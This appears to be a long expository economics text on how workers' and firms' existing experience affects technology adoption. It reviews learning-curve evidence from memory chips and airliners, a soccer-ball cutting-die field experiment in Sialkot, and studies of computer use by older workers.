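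The advantage is limited because a and e, like the size of Parente's loss, are not known in advance. But the derivation does link the loss to things researchers can observe, such as how fast people learn and how much equally experienced people differ in output. *Adjustment Costs, Learning-by-Doing, and Technology Adoption under Uncertainty* gives some support to Parente's approach. It finds that when lost expertise is the only cost of adopting, the approach's main implications still hold if firms are uncertain about the future.

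The result in the first example depends on the rule that workers can move up only one grade at a time. If the expert could go straight to the third grade up, the expert would produce 0.94 there, more than the 0.85 from staying, because quality compounds by 20 percent a grade while uncertainty never rises above 0.4. When Jovanovic and Nyarko let workers choose any grade, they rule out endless leaps by assuming that uncertainty builds up until a long enough leap is worthless. The condition on a·g still works under that assumption, so when a·g is below 1, less skilled workers leap at least as far as skilled ones.

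An expert who turns down the next version of a tool may still have good reason to take up a much later one. Experts who do switch need not choose the newest technology. In Parente (2000), *Learning-by-Using and the Switch to Better Machines*, firms that change machines don't always choose the most advanced ones.

### Workers who care about the future

The expert in the first example doesn't switch because the model includes only the current round. Switching lowers the expert's output by 0.04 in this round, but in the next round the expert would produce about 1.00 on the new technology instead of 0.87 on the old one. An expert who gives next round's output at least a third of the weight of this round's would therefore switch, and would still produce more than the novice, who produces 0.98 in the next round.

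Learning more about the old technology is a poor way to prepare for the new one. If the novice switches and then does one job, their uncertainty about the new technology is 0.08. If they do the job on the old technology and then switch, it is 0.24, because half of what they learned does not carry over and the new element is still unfamiliar.

Karp and Lee prove that, in general, even an expert will eventually leave the old technology if they give the future enough weight. Overtaking can still happen if people give the future only a little weight, as Jovanovic and Nyarko had already found in 1994, but not if they give it enough. Someone who never switches can produce at most 1 − w in any round, while someone who keeps switching may start lower but eventually has output that grows by a factor of g each round. If the future matters enough, that growing output is worth more.

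Caring about the future never makes people less willing to switch in this model, whether a·g is above or below 1. The novice in the second example, who stayed to avoid losing 0.02, would switch at once if next round's output counted an eighth as much as this round's. When Karp and Lee solved the model numerically for grades 10, 30 and 50 percent better than the last, more patient firms switched over a wider range of skill in every case.

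Patience also affects whether output falls just after a switch. People who care only about the current round switch only if they expect to produce more immediately, while forward-looking people will accept a temporary fall. Karp and Lee show that anyone with some patience who is indifferent between switching and keeping the old technology would produce less at first if they switched.

Patience is a strong objection to overtaking for firms that expect to last, but a weaker one for individual workers. Firms in Karp and Lee's model live forever and can always expect another improvement, while workers retire. Workers may also be unable to afford a period of lower pay, however much they care about the future. In Parente's model, adoption depends on how well capital markets work, and Karp and Lee associate high discount rates with poor access to finance. A young worker with no savings may be unable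 to cover the lost pay while learning something new, even with decades left to recover it.

Experts might also learn from people who have already switched. Karp and Lee give the example of word processing, where one person's experience helps someone who uses a typewriter more than someone who uses pen and paper. Such help can change an expert's decision only if it comes early, while the people who switched are still using something similar to the expert's technology. The prospect of help could lead forward-looking people to switch sooner, so that they can go on learning from people ahead of them, or later, so that more people will have experience to share.

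### What the model implies about age

The model does not include age. The variable x measures how uncertain someone is about one technology, and young workers don't necessarily have a higher x. For example, the German turner who qualified in 1989 already had a low x for manual machines. To predict differences by age, we need to add how skill with the old technology varies with age and how long each person has left to work.

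Suppose the workers in the first example value every round equally until they retire. With two rounds left, an expert who switches produces 0.81 and then 1.00, or 1.81 in all, while one who stays produces 0.85 and then 0.87, or 1.72. With one round left, the expert again chooses between producing 0.81 by switching and 0.85 by staying.

| | One round before retirement | Two rounds before retirement |
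|---|---|---|
| Expert | Stays | Switches |
| Novice | Switches | Switches |

In this example, only the expert who is about to retire keeps the old technology. An expert with more working years left would switch, and so would a novice about to retire. A survey comparing older experts with younger novices would therefore show an age gap, caused by the combination of old skills and a short career horizon.

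How close to retirement a worker must be before switching stops being worthwhile depends on how long a round lasts. A farmer gets one result per crop, so at most two or three a year, while a surgeon may operate several times a week. If two operations were enough to recover the cost of switching, hardly any surgeon would be too old for a new technique. But surgeons keep improving after hundreds of operations, which the simple model can't explain. Jovanovic and Nyarko explain this by supposing that complex work involves many decisions at once, and that a mistake in any of them reduces the value of the rest. Complex skills should therefore take longer to rebuild, so in occupations that depend on them, approaching retirement should start to discourage switching at a younger age.

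A short horizon can also lead people to adopt new technologies more often. Mateos-Planas (2000), in *Technology Adoption with Finite Horizons*, considers someone with a fixed number of years to work, a steadily improving choice of technologies and a cost for each adoption. Skill with one technology doesn't carry over to the next. The best plan may be to master some technologies and replace others before mastering them, in which case the mastered ones generally come first. Near the end of a career there is little time to benefit from mastery, so it can make sense to change tools often and use each of them moderately well. According to the published version (2004), adoption may become more or less frequent with age, depending on the model's parameters.

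MacDonald and Weisbach (2004), in *The Economics of Has-beens*, assume that older workers find it uneconomic to update their skills. They find that technical progress can then reduce those workers' earnings enough for pay within an occupation to fall with age. This result describes what happens to people who don't update, so it isn't evidence that older people won't.

The person with the old skill may not be the one who decides whether to switch, either. An employer whose own experts would lose by switching can hire someone who already knows the new technology. Hobler (2025), in *Worker Mobility and the Diffusion of Radical Technologies*, used LinkedIn career histories to study American firms that adopted predictive AI, the main form of AI that firms took up in the 2010s. When firms adopted it, their excess probability of hiring from earlier adopters, compared with other firms, jumped by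 15 percent. At first they mostly hired experienced workers rather than junior ones. These findings are correlations from sectors that use digital technology heavily, but they show how a firm's first users of a new technology can be experienced people even if its existing experts would rather keep the old one.

Whether experience speeds or slows adoption therefore depends largely on how much skill carries over from the old technology to the new one, which should vary by technology. Jovanovic and Nyarko expected much of it to carry over for computer chips, because each generation builds on the one before.

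## How much experience carries over from one technology to the next

Researchers can test Jovanovic and Nyarko's expectation about computer chips because chip makers bring out a new generation every few years and market analysts track what each firm ships. The expectation was mostly wrong for the standard memory chip. In most generations, experience with the previous chip gave a firm little or no measurable help with the next.

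### Measuring carry-over with a learning curve

Wright's formula for the labour needed to build airframes is an example of a learning curve. In the usual form of such a curve, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output doubles:

cost of the Nth unit = cost of the first unit × N^(−b).

That percentage, the learning rate, is 1 − 2^(−b). With Wright's b of one third, the learning rate is about 20 percent. If the first unit takes 1,000 hours and the rate is exactly 20 percent, the second takes 800, the fourth 640 and the 64th 262.

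Researchers measure how much experience carries over by counting each unit made with the old technology as a fraction, τ, of a new one. A firm that has made M old units and is now making its Nth new one has experience N + τM. Suppose a firm has made 64 old units, and the new product has the learning curve just described.

| Weight of an old unit (τ) | Hours for the first new unit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
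| 0.1 | 525 |
| 0.5 | 324 |
| 1 | 261 |

Even if only half of its experience carries over, the firm keeps more than 90 percent of the saving in hours, because most of the saving comes from the first few units. A low τ can therefore still mean a large head start. The quantity τ differs from Jovanovic and Nyarko's *a*, which measures how much of a worker's uncertainty carries over.

A learning curve doesn't show why costs fall. Jovanovic and Nyarko point out that much apparent learning by doing comes from costly investment at the start, such as training the workforce and assigning extra engineers. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the curve in chip making to deliberate efforts to raise quality and cut costs, not to production volume itself. A firm that stopped those efforts might learn little however much it produced.

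### Memory chips and an airliner

Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, studied seven generations of dynamic random access memory (DRAM), the chips that hold a computer's working data, using quarterly shipment data for 32 firms from 1974 to 1992. Learning in this industry mostly means making fewer faulty chips. As much as 90 percent of output may be faulty early on, and with experience this can fall below 10 percent.

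Irwin and Klenow did not have data on the firms' costs, so they inferred them from market prices and each firm's market share, assuming that firms with lower costs sell more. They found that costs fell by about 20 percent on average with each doubling of experience. A firm learned about three times as much from making one more chip itself as it did from another firm making one more.

They then let output of the previous generation count as experience with the next.

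| Move to a new chip | Weight of an old chip (τ) |
|---|---|
| 4K to 16K | 0.36 |
| 16K to a five-volt version of the 16K | About 0 |
| 16K to 64K | 0.31, but statistically indistinguishable from 0 |
| 64K to 256K | 0 |
| 256K to 1M | 0.13 |
| 1M to 4M | 0 |
| 4M to 16M | 0 |

The 0.13 estimate can amount to a substantial head start, since a firm that had made 100 million 256K chips would start on the 1M chip with experience worth about 13 million of the new ones. Where the estimate is zero, even a very large output of the old chip gave no noticeable head start. One possible reason, which Irwin and Klenow take from an earlier study of the Japanese industry, is that each type of chip needs its own fabrication process and its own photomasks, the templates for its circuits. Much of the improvement in quality comes from improving the masks, which can't be used for another type of chip.

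The pattern of entry fits this. When the industry moved to the 64K chip, seven firms that had never made DRAMs entered successfully and five existing makers left.

These estimates are not very reliable, however. The one for the 64K chip is nearly as large as the one for the 16K chip, so the data may be too noisy to detect carry-over there. In the two cases with clear carry-over, including it raises the estimated learning rate sharply, from 29 to 44 percent and from 18 to 35 percent, which suggests that the data don't separate the speed of learning from carry-over very well. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* also finds less learning in DRAMs after allowing for firms that make several products. The result may not hold for other chips either. *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (Gruber, 1998) found that learning across generations was pervasive in EPROMs, memory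 chips that keep their contents when the power is off.

Experience carried over much better between two versions of an airliner. *Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) used Lockheed's records of the labour hours that went into each L-1011 TriStar, a wide-bodied jet built from 1970 to 1984. In the late 1970s Lockheed introduced the L-1011-500, which had a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors, and a different cargo compartment and galley. The same plants made both versions on the same production line.

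Benkard estimates τ at 0.70, with a standard error of 0.07. The first -500 therefore took about 25 percent more labour than another plane of the original type would have. If Lockheed had gone on building equal numbers of both versions, each would still have needed about 11 percent more labour than a single version, because experience with one counted only partly towards the other.

Benkard was surprised that only 70 percent of experience carried over between two such similar planes, and treated that figure as an upper limit for an entirely different aircraft.

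### Experience that fades

Lockheed also lost experience with the plane it was already building. Labour hours per plane fell along an ordinary learning curve until the 112th plane, which took 226,000 hours, about one sixth as many as the first. They then rose, although the company had not changed its production methods much.

Benkard explains the rise mainly by organisational forgetting, in which a firm's experience wears away unless new production replaces it. In the model, experience at the start of a month is

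E(this month) = δ × E(last month) + planes built last month,

where δ is the share that survives each month. The estimate of δ is 0.96, so 61 percent of the firm's experience survives a year and half of it is gone after about 17 months. Output ranged from 4 to 42 planes a year, and in slow years Lockheed built too few planes to replace the experience it was losing.

The main evidence for this explanation is that it fits the data well. The model with forgetting and incomplete carry-over leaves about 7 percent of the variation in labour hours unexplained, compared with about 45 percent for a curve based on cumulative output alone. Hours per plane peaked after output had recovered, which counts against another explanation Benkard considered, that Lockheed had kept idle workers on during the slump. In that case, hours per plane should have peaked when output was lowest. A strike in 1977 could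 not account for the rise in hours either.

This loss differs from obsolescence because the technology stays the same and the know-how disappears. It may have come from turnover and job changes rather than from individuals forgetting. Lockheed laid people off when orders fell and often couldn't rehire them later. Under its union agreement, senior workers could also move into vacancies or displace junior colleagues, so a single opening could lead to as many as ten people changing jobs, each of whom had to learn new tasks. Benkard's data cannot separate these effects from individual forgetting, though Benkard doubts that a person's skills would fade so fast.

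If experience fades, recent practice matters more than total practice. With δ at 0.96, a firm that produces at a steady rate has more than 90 percent of its maximum experience after five years. People presumably forget more slowly, but for the same reason, years in a job are a poor measure of how much skill a worker could lose by switching. A machinist with thirty years in the trade who last used a manual lathe ten years ago may have little manual skill left to lose.

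### Where the know-how is kept

Levitt, List and Syverson (2013), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, traced learning through hundreds of processes at a major car maker's assembly plant. They found that workers were an important channel for this learning but did not retain most of the knowledge themselves. Levitt and colleagues consider this consistent with the plant's systems for measuring and improving productivity.

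Suppose a worker notices that a door seal often goes on crooked, and an engineer adds a guide to hold it straight. A newcomer can then fit the seal correctly on the first day, and the worker who found the fault has no advantage at that task. The plant keeps the improvement even if that worker leaves.

Firms can do the same across plants. IBM engineers quoted by Irwin and Klenow said that plants in Sindelfingen and Burlington regularly compared the causes of faults in their 64K chips, and that quality rose at both. This takes work and doesn't always fully succeed. According to *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, some of what people learn while developing a new process is specific to the place where they develop it, so firms lose it when they move the process elsewhere.

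When a firm's know-how is in its equipment and routines, a worker's age is a poor predictor of who will adapt to a new technology. A 55-year-old and a 25-year-old who start on a redesigned line both rely on the same guides, checklists and fault reports. Neither has much skill of their own that the change could make obsolete, so premise 3 of the argument about younger workers, that they have less skill tied to the old technology, matters much less. Adaptation depends instead on whether the firm revises its routines. An office that keeps tested instructions for its AI system in a shared file could similarly narrow the gap between its older and younger staff.

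How far this applies depends on the work. Benkard distinguishes industries such as chemicals and semiconductors, where engineers learn by adjusting the process, from aircraft and shipbuilding, where workers get better by repeating their tasks. A car plant with good records may be closer to the first kind, and a surgeon or a trial lawyer is surely closer to the second. We can't tell from one plant where most workers fall between the two.

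People can also learn how to use a technology from others who use it. Foster and Rosenzweig (1995), in *Learning by Doing and Learning from Others*, followed a nationally representative sample of rural Indian households as they adopted the high-yielding seeds of the Green Revolution, the spread of improved crops that began in the 1960s. Not knowing how to manage the new seeds was a significant barrier to adoption, which shrank as farmers gained experience. Both a farmer's own experience and that of neighbours made the seeds more profitable.

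The effect of neighbours is hard to establish, because good rain in a village could make everyone's new seeds profitable at once and look like shared learning. Olken explains in *Technology Lecture 1* that a survey from a single point in time cannot separate shared learning from the effect of rain. Foster and Rosenzweig got around this problem by using the timing in their data, which covered the same households over several seasons.

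The Indian evidence is closer to individual workers than that on chips or aircraft, since the households made their own decisions and bore the results. But it concerns how people learn a new technology, not how much their old skill helps or hinders them. It suggests that a farmer who starts with no useful experience can partly make up for it by learning from neighbours. Two farmers of the same age and experience could adopt at different times only because one has neighbours who already grow the new seeds.

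### A better method that workers had reason to block

Workers may also resist a technology they could learn quite easily. *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2017) describes such a case in Sialkot, a Pakistani city whose firms make about 30 million soccer balls a year. The researchers had a new cutting tool made and gave it to some of the firms, planning to study how it spread to the rest. Hardly any of the firms that received it used it.

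Most soccer balls consist of 20 hexagons and 12 pentagons, which a worker cuts from sheets of artificial leather by pressing down on a metal die. Unlike hexagons, pentagons don't fit together without gaps, and even experienced cutters wasted 20 to 24 percent of a sheet when cutting them. The new die arranges the pentagons more tightly, so a cutter gets about 272 from a sheet instead of about 250. This lowers total costs by roughly 1 percent, in an industry with average profit margins of 8 percent.

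In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 firms chosen at random. Fifteen months later, only five had used it to make more than 1,000 balls. The reason the other firms gave most often for not adopting it was resistance from employees.

More than 90 percent of firms in Sialkot paid purely by the piece. The new die slowed cutters down, at least while they were learning, so they would have earned less, while the owner kept the savings on material. Some workers therefore misled owners about how useful the die was. One large firm that paid its cutters a monthly salary plus a bonus had not received a free die, but bought 40. According to *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, a summary of the study by the research centre J-PAL, worker and manager ability, firm size and output quality did not explain which firms adopted the die.

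In September 2013 the researchers ran a second experiment with the 31 firms from the first group that were still in business. They offered one cutter and one printer at each of 15 firms a bonus of about a month's earnings for showing the owner that they could use the new die. The other 16 firms received only a reminder of the die's benefits and an offer of another demonstration. Among firms that had not yet adopted the die, five of the 13 in the bonus group adopted it within six months, compared with none of the 13 in the other group.

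The bonuses came to $270 a firm, while the die would save the median firm about $413 a month, so owners could easily have paid such a bonus themselves. Atkin and colleagues suggest that the owners either didn't think of it or found it too much trouble to change how they paid employees.

The sample is small, though the effect remains statistically significant in tests designed for small samples. A more important limitation is that the researchers also told owners in the bonus group about the conflict over pay and explained it. The experiment therefore shows that the bonus and the explanation had an effect together, but not how much of it came from the bonus alone.

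### Telling lost skill from bad incentives

The cutters' skill in Sialkot carried over imperfectly, since the die slowed them at first. But even if cutting pentagons took twice as long, the extra labour would add only about 0.15 percent to a typical firm's costs, while the saving in material was about 0.98 percent. The firm stood to gain from adopting the die and the cutters did not, though an owner might easily have concluded that they were too set in their ways to learn.

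To tell the two explanations apart in general, researchers would have to vary pay and experience separately.

| Comparison | If old skill carries over badly | If pay discourages adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Experts and beginners, both on a fixed salary | Experts gain less output by switching | Experts and beginners gain about the same |
| Equally experienced workers, some on piece rates and some on a salary | Both groups resist about equally | Workers on piece rates resist more |
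| The same workers before and after a guarantee of their earnings | Experts' output still falls when they switch | Resistance fades and output holds up |

The bonus experiment in Sialkot resembles the last of these comparisons. It varied pay but not experience, so it can't show whether older cutters had more to lose than younger ones.

Both causes can operate together. Suppose an expert cuts 600 panels a day with the old die and a beginner cuts 400, and both manage 300 while learning the new one. On piece rates, the expert's pay falls by half and the beginner's by a quarter. The expert has more to lose because of skill with the old die, but bears the loss only because the firm pays by the piece. If the firm paid fixed salaries, it would bear the loss instead, and the age gap in resistance might disappear even though experts still lost more output than beginners.

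A month's bonus or guaranteed earnings during training would not help workers whose skills are about to lose their value for good, and those who expect that loss would still have a reason to resist the technology. Atkin and colleagues contrast the soccer-ball cutters with the skilled artisans in many well-known histories of resistance, who faced machines that would replace them. The new die used slightly more cutting labour, so if anything it would have raised demand for cutters.

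### From firms to workers

In the estimates for chips and aircraft, the weight of old experience ranges from zero, in four of the seven moves between memory chips, to 0.70 between two versions of the same airliner. Some experience is therefore specific to one technology even when the next is very similar. No single figure applies to all technologies, and Gruber's contrary result for EPROMs shows how much results can differ within one industry.

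Most of these studies measure firms because firms count what they produce and sell, but few firms record each worker's output on both the old technology and the new one. A firm can lose experience even when its workers keep their skills. If a chip engineer leaves for a new competitor, the first firm loses know-how and the second gains some, but the engineer may have lost none. Irwin and Klenow could not tell how much of the learning that passed between firms came from people changing jobs. The seven firms that were newcomers to the 64K chip had never made DRAMs, but some of their engineers may have.

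Conversely, a firm may keep its know-how after the people who developed it have left, as the car plant suggests. An estimate of how much experience carries over within firms could therefore be too low or too high for their workers.

Tasks also differ in how much there is to learn. Jovanovic and Nyarko report that gains from learning range from a few percent in some tasks that individuals do alone to tenfold in group activities such as assembling airframes. Where practice raises a person's output by only a few percent, an experienced worker could lose that entire gain by switching to a tool that is 10 percent better and still produce more than before.

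## Whether younger workers adopted computers first

Computers are the best-studied earlier test of the argument about younger workers, partly because the US government began asking people in 1984 whether they used one at work. If skill with older tools holds people back, the young have less of it, and no other advantage of experience makes up for this (premises 2, 3 and 5), computer use should fall steadily as experience rises. The American evidence only partly fits that prediction. Older workers started later on average, but they fell behind mainly as they neared retirement. Among men who had only finished high school, those with more experience were ahead. By the mid-2010s, the age gap in computer use at work had largely closed.

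### College graduates and high-school graduates

Weinberg's 2002 study compares men with different amounts of experience, separately for college and high-school graduates. It covers computer use and the return to experience, meaning how much more an experienced worker earns than an otherwise similar beginner.

| | College graduates | High-school graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Who used computers most | Young men | Experienced men |
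| Return to experience | Stayed flat | Rose |

The college graduates fit the traditional vintage model. Weinberg's explanation for the high-school graduates is that computers complemented skills the men already had. For example, a stock-control program is more useful to a warehouse clerk who can tell from twenty years' work when its figures are wrong. In Jovanovic and Nyarko's terms, a·g would be above 1 for the clerk's work and below 1 for much of the work college graduates do.

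An unchanged return to experience is weak evidence of obsolescence on its own, and the contrast with high-school graduates is more informative. In *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, Deming and Noray (2020) model the return to experience as the net result of learning on the job, which raises it, and obsolescence, which lowers it. An unchanged return could therefore mean that computers affected neither, or that they affected both and the effects offset each other.

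But promotion might explain the high-school result without complementarity. A man who starts on a loading dock at 18 and becomes a supervisor at 40 may get a computer with the new job, even if nothing he learned on the dock helps him use it. If firms also wanted more supervisors in those years, the return to experience would rise too. Only comparing men in the same job could rule this out.

In *Experience and Technology Adoption*, Weinberg (2004) used computers to measure new technology. He found evidence that existing human capital and computer adoption were complements, but also that young workers were better able to adapt. He concluded that technological change was an important reason for changes in the return to experience.

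The two findings are compatible if human capital includes schooling. Schleife's *Computer Use and the Employment Status of Older Workers* reports Weinberg's finding that schooling is particularly beneficial at the start of a career. New college graduates therefore have strong, recently learned general skills and few skills tied to old tools. New high-school graduates have less schooling and probably learn most of their useful skills at work, so experience matters more for them.

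### Computer use close to retirement

*The Impact of Technological Change on Older Workers* (Friedberg, 2001) used two American surveys. The Current Population Survey, a large monthly household survey, shows how computer use varied by age. The Health and Retirement Study follows people over 50 and shows when they stopped working.

Computer use was "surprisingly flat over most ages", according to an earlier version of Friedberg's paper. Schleife reports that in the published version (2003), use hardly changed up to age 53 and then fell among people in their late fifties and sixties. Those birth cohorts had previously kept pace with younger workers, so their schooling can't easily explain why they later fell behind. Friedberg's published version concludes that impending retirement, "rather than age alone", explains older workers' low use.

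This pattern fits the vintage argument poorly. A worker gains about as much experience between 30 and 40 as between 50 and 60, so if old skills were the main obstacle, use should already have been falling among people in their thirties. But a flat average can hide opposite trends. Suppose computer use falls from 60 to 50 percent between ages 25 and 50 among college graduates and rises from 30 to 40 percent among high-school graduates. If the groups are the same size, overall use is 45 percent at both ages. Weinberg's split result is some evidence of such opposite trends.

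German men show a similar drop in computer use late in their careers. Schleife studied 3,638 men who worked full-time in 1997. After allowing for schooling, occupation, pay, home computer use and type of firm, men aged 35 to 54 were about as likely to use a computer at work as men aged 25 to 34. Men aged 55 to 64 were 10 percentage points less likely. Adão and colleagues found similar use among older and younger Germans in comparable occupations, but a comparison of broad age groups could miss a drop in the last ten years of work.

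The speed of change also seems to matter. Schleife compared occupations with the same average level of computer use in 1997. Where that average had risen by an extra 10 points since 1994, men aged 55 to 64 were 2.7 points less likely to use a computer, while men aged 26 to 45 were only 1.2 points less likely. *Technological Change and Retirement Decisions of Older Workers* (Bartel and Sicherman, 1993) found a comparable pattern among older American men. Those in industries where technology consistently changed quickly tended to retire later, apparently because they trained regularly. An unexpected acceleration led men to retire sooner, since they would have needed more retraining than was worthwhile.

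Friedberg also found that computer users retired later than non-users. In an early version of the paper, non-users were 28 percent more likely to leave work between 1992 and 1994. Computer skills may have kept people in work, or people who planned to keep working may have been more likely to learn them. To separate the two explanations, Friedberg predicted each older worker's computer use from the average among prime-age workers in the same type of job, which an older individual's retirement plans can't affect. With this method, Friedberg estimated that using a computer lowered the probability of retirement by 30 percent.

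The method assumes that jobs with many computers don't encourage late retirement for some other reason. Office work is less tiring than construction work, for example, and people may stay in it longer with or without a computer. Friedberg controlled for many job characteristics, but it is hard to be sure these were enough.

Schleife's results cast some doubt on whether computer use itself kept older men in work. Among 581 German men aged 50 to 60, about 39 percent of non-users had left full-time work four years later, compared with about 30 percent of users. The difference became statistically insignificant once Schleife controlled for the men's other characteristics and their firms. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect, and German pension rules at the time let many people retire early whether or not they could use a computer.

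### Obsolete skill, a short career horizon or slower learning

Economists have three main explanations for low computer use among older workers. Their old skills may make switching less worthwhile, they may have too few years left to repay the effort, or they may learn more slowly with age. All three predict that a 60-year-old will use a computer less than a 30-year-old, so an age gap alone doesn't favor any of them, and distinguishing between each pair of explanations requires a separate comparison.

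| Explanations to separate | What to observe | What would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Obsolete skill or short horizon | 55-year-olds new to an occupation and 55-year-olds with thirty years in it, all retiring at the same age | If old skill is the obstacle, the newcomers use computers more. If the horizon is, both groups use them equally little. |
| Short horizon or slower learning | Workers just before and just after a birth date from which a new law raises the pension age | If the horizon is the obstacle, those who must work longer learn more. If slow learning is, the law makes no difference. |
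| Obsolete skill or slower learning | 25- and 55-year-olds with no experience of the old tools, on the same compulsory paid course | If old skill is the obstacle, both groups learn equally fast. If age slows learning, the 55-year-olds take longer. |

These methods are all somewhat less reliable in practice. People who change occupation at 55 are probably unusually adaptable. A higher pension age also keeps some non-users working when they would otherwise have left, so researchers should compare the two groups before either can retire.

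The studies of computers come closest to the pension test, because Friedberg examined how near people were to retirement. But workers of the same age mostly retire within a few years of each other. If learning slowed sharply from the mid-fifties, computer use would vary with age in much the same way as if approaching retirement were the cause.

Home computer use offers a rough check on whether older workers used computers less because they had fewer working years left, since a home computer is still useful after retirement. In Schleife's data, men aged 55 to 64 were 19 percentage points less likely than men aged 25 to 34 to use a computer at work. Controlling for home use reduced the gap to 11 points. So part of the gap at work was associated with a gap at home, which a short career horizon doesn't directly explain. It might still explain the home gap indirectly, because people who learn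 to use a computer at work are more likely to buy one.

In a survey of the printing industry and wholesale trade, *ICT and older workers* found that older workers used information technology less, chose simpler applications and had more trouble with them. Slower learning or less practice could explain this result.

British evidence is harder to explain by slower learning with age. Borghans and ter Weel (2002), in *Do Older Workers Have More Trouble Using a Computer Than Younger Workers?*, found that older workers had fewer computer skills, but that the main gap was between people aged 20 to 29 and everyone else. If learning slowed gradually with age, skills should keep falling from one age group to the next. Having fewer working years left doesn't explain the gap either, because a 35-year-old still has thirty years to use a new skill. A more likely explanation is that the youngest group had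 used computers at school.

Borghans and ter Weel also point out that employers may decide who gets a computer. An hour saved is worth twice as much to a firm if the worker earns £20 an hour instead of £10, so firms have a reason to equip well-paid workers first, and many of those are experienced. Once Borghans and ter Weel allowed for pay and tasks, computer use didn't depend on age. But this result could understate the difficulty older workers had if those who couldn't use computers ended up doing other tasks.

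### Workers who left school before computers

In surveys from the 1980s and 1990s, older workers differed from younger ones in more than age. Hudomiet and Willis (2021), in *Computerization, Obsolescence, and the Length of Working Life*, note that almost every American who had retired by 2017 finished high school before computers had much influence on jobs. Those who learned to use a computer for work had to do so after their education ended.

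A difference between cohorts can look like an effect of ageing, as in the example of three workers who were different ages when the personal computer arrived in the early 1980s.

| Worker | Left high school | Age when the personal computer arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 60 in 1990 | 1948 | About 52 |
| Aged 30 in 1990 | 1978 | About 22 |
| Aged 60 in 2017 | 1975 | About 25 |

In 2017, a typical 60-year-old used a computer about as much as younger colleagues in the same occupation. In 1990, a 60-year-old probably used one less than a 30-year-old did, but the 2017 pattern suggests that age alone doesn't explain that gap. Schooling doesn't explain the difference between the two 60-year-olds either, since both left school before the personal computer existed. The person who turned 60 in 2017 was at an earlier stage of their career when it arrived, so they had more time to learn to use it.

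Hudomiet and Willis use survey data covering 191 occupations from 1984 to 2017 to show that younger workers generally adopted computers first. Among college graduates, between 20 and 50 percent used computers at work in the 1980s, depending on age. Their age gap was largest in the 1980s and early 1990s and had disappeared by the mid-2010s. The gap among high-school graduates was smaller and peaked later in the 1990s, because few of them had used computers before then. Computer programmers never had a gap, since all of them used computers from the start. In some sales jobs and among property managers, older workers still used computers less than younger ones around 2010.

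The high-school result doesn't quite match Weinberg's, but the two studies compared different groups. Weinberg compared men with different amounts of work experience, while Hudomiet and Willis included women and mainly compared workers over 50 with those in their forties. Both results could be right if computer use rises through the first decades of a career and falls at the end.

The closing of the gap shows that people of 60 can use computers, but not that they learn new technology as fast as anyone else. By 2017 computers were no longer new, and a 60-year-old had had decades to practise. Some of the improvement may also have come from non-users retiring. The survey had no question about computer use at work after 2003, so the later figures are for internet use.

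To study retirement, Hudomiet and Willis estimate a "knowledge gap", the probability that a computer would be useful in an older worker's job but the worker doesn't know how to use one:

knowledge gap = P(useful) × [1 − P(knows how, if useful)].

*The IT Revolution and Labor Market Activity of Older Workers* (National Bureau of Economic Research, 2021) assumes that computers are equally useful to workers aged 40 to 49 and those over 50 in the same kind of job, and that everyone under 50 learns to use one if it is useful. For example, if 70 percent of secretaries in their forties use word processors and 60 percent of those over 50 do, the gap is 10 points. P(useful), the probability that a word processor is useful in the job, is then 0.7 for both groups, and six sevenths of the older secretaries whose jobs call for a word processor know how to use one.

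Hudomiet and Willis accept that the measure is more safely read as a difference in computer use. Despite its name, it doesn't measure what workers know. An older secretary might know how to use a word processor but prefer the typewriter, or have an employer who gave the new machines to younger staff.

Where the gap was 10 points, an extra 1 to 1.4 percent of workers aged 50 to 69 left the labour force each year, on top of an average of 8 percent. Earnings were also lower. These figures compare the same kinds of workers in years with larger and smaller gaps, so they don't simply reflect early retirement in certain occupations. They could still be misleading if something else changed both computer use and retirement in an occupation at the same time.

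Workers aged 55 to 59 with larger gaps also expected to retire sooner. On average, workers gave themselves a 31 percent chance of working past 65, and a 10-point gap was associated with a chance 6.6 points lower. Obsolete skills may therefore lead people to plan shorter careers, which weakens their incentive to learn. If so, the two explanations reinforce each other, and it would be a mistake to assign each a fixed share of the age gap.

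### A typist who moves to word processing

Typing is a hard case because only some of an expert typist's skills keep their value on a word processor. Zoghi and Pabilonia (2006) observe in *Which Workers Gain Upon Adopting a Computer?* that typists can transfer their skill on the QWERTY keyboard to a word processor but differ in how fast they learn the rest. Expert typists can also type a page without mistakes and judge its layout before starting. These skills save a great deal of time on a typewriter, where a mistake or a change of mind can mean retyping the whole page, but they matter much less on a word processor.

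Suppose an expert types a letter in 5 minutes and a beginner in 10, and the boss always asks for changes. On a typewriter, the expert types each letter twice, while the beginner, who also spoils a page, types it three times. On a word processor, both type it once, then the expert spends 1 minute on corrections and the beginner spends 2.

| | Minutes per letter, typewriter | Minutes per letter, word processor | Letters per hour, before and after |
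|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 10 | 6 | 6, then 10 |
| Beginner | 30 | 12 | 2, then 5 |

The expert gains four letters an hour and the beginner three, so on output alone the expert has more reason to switch. But the expert used to produce three times as much as the beginner and now produces only twice as much. If pay followed output, the return to experience would fall even though the experienced typist gained more from the new machine. Weinberg's two groups don't show this combination, but because it is possible, a falling return to experience doesn't prove that experienced workers were slow to adopt.

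If each of them must also spend 60 hours learning, with no output during that time, the expert gives up 360 letters and makes them up after 90 hours on the word processor. The beginner gives up 120 and makes them up after 40 hours. Even a 58-year-old expert who needed three times as long to learn would break even after 270 hours, or about two months of full-time work.

With these numbers, having few working years left would deter only someone who was about to leave. If many typists in their late fifties kept their typewriters, then either learning took much longer than this or the benefits went to someone else. A typist on a fixed salary has to make the effort to learn but isn't paid more for the extra letters, which benefit the employer.

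Canadian data suggest that earlier computer experience helps late adopters. Zoghi and Pabilonia followed workers who didn't use a computer in 1999 or 2001, when 62 percent of Canadian workers already did. Within a year of adopting one, the average worker earned 3.6 percent more than a worker who never used one, and the gain was larger for those with significant computer experience from earlier jobs. Their figures imply that about 14 percent of the over-40s who didn't use a computer in 1999 were using one a year later, compared with about 18 percent of younger non-users.

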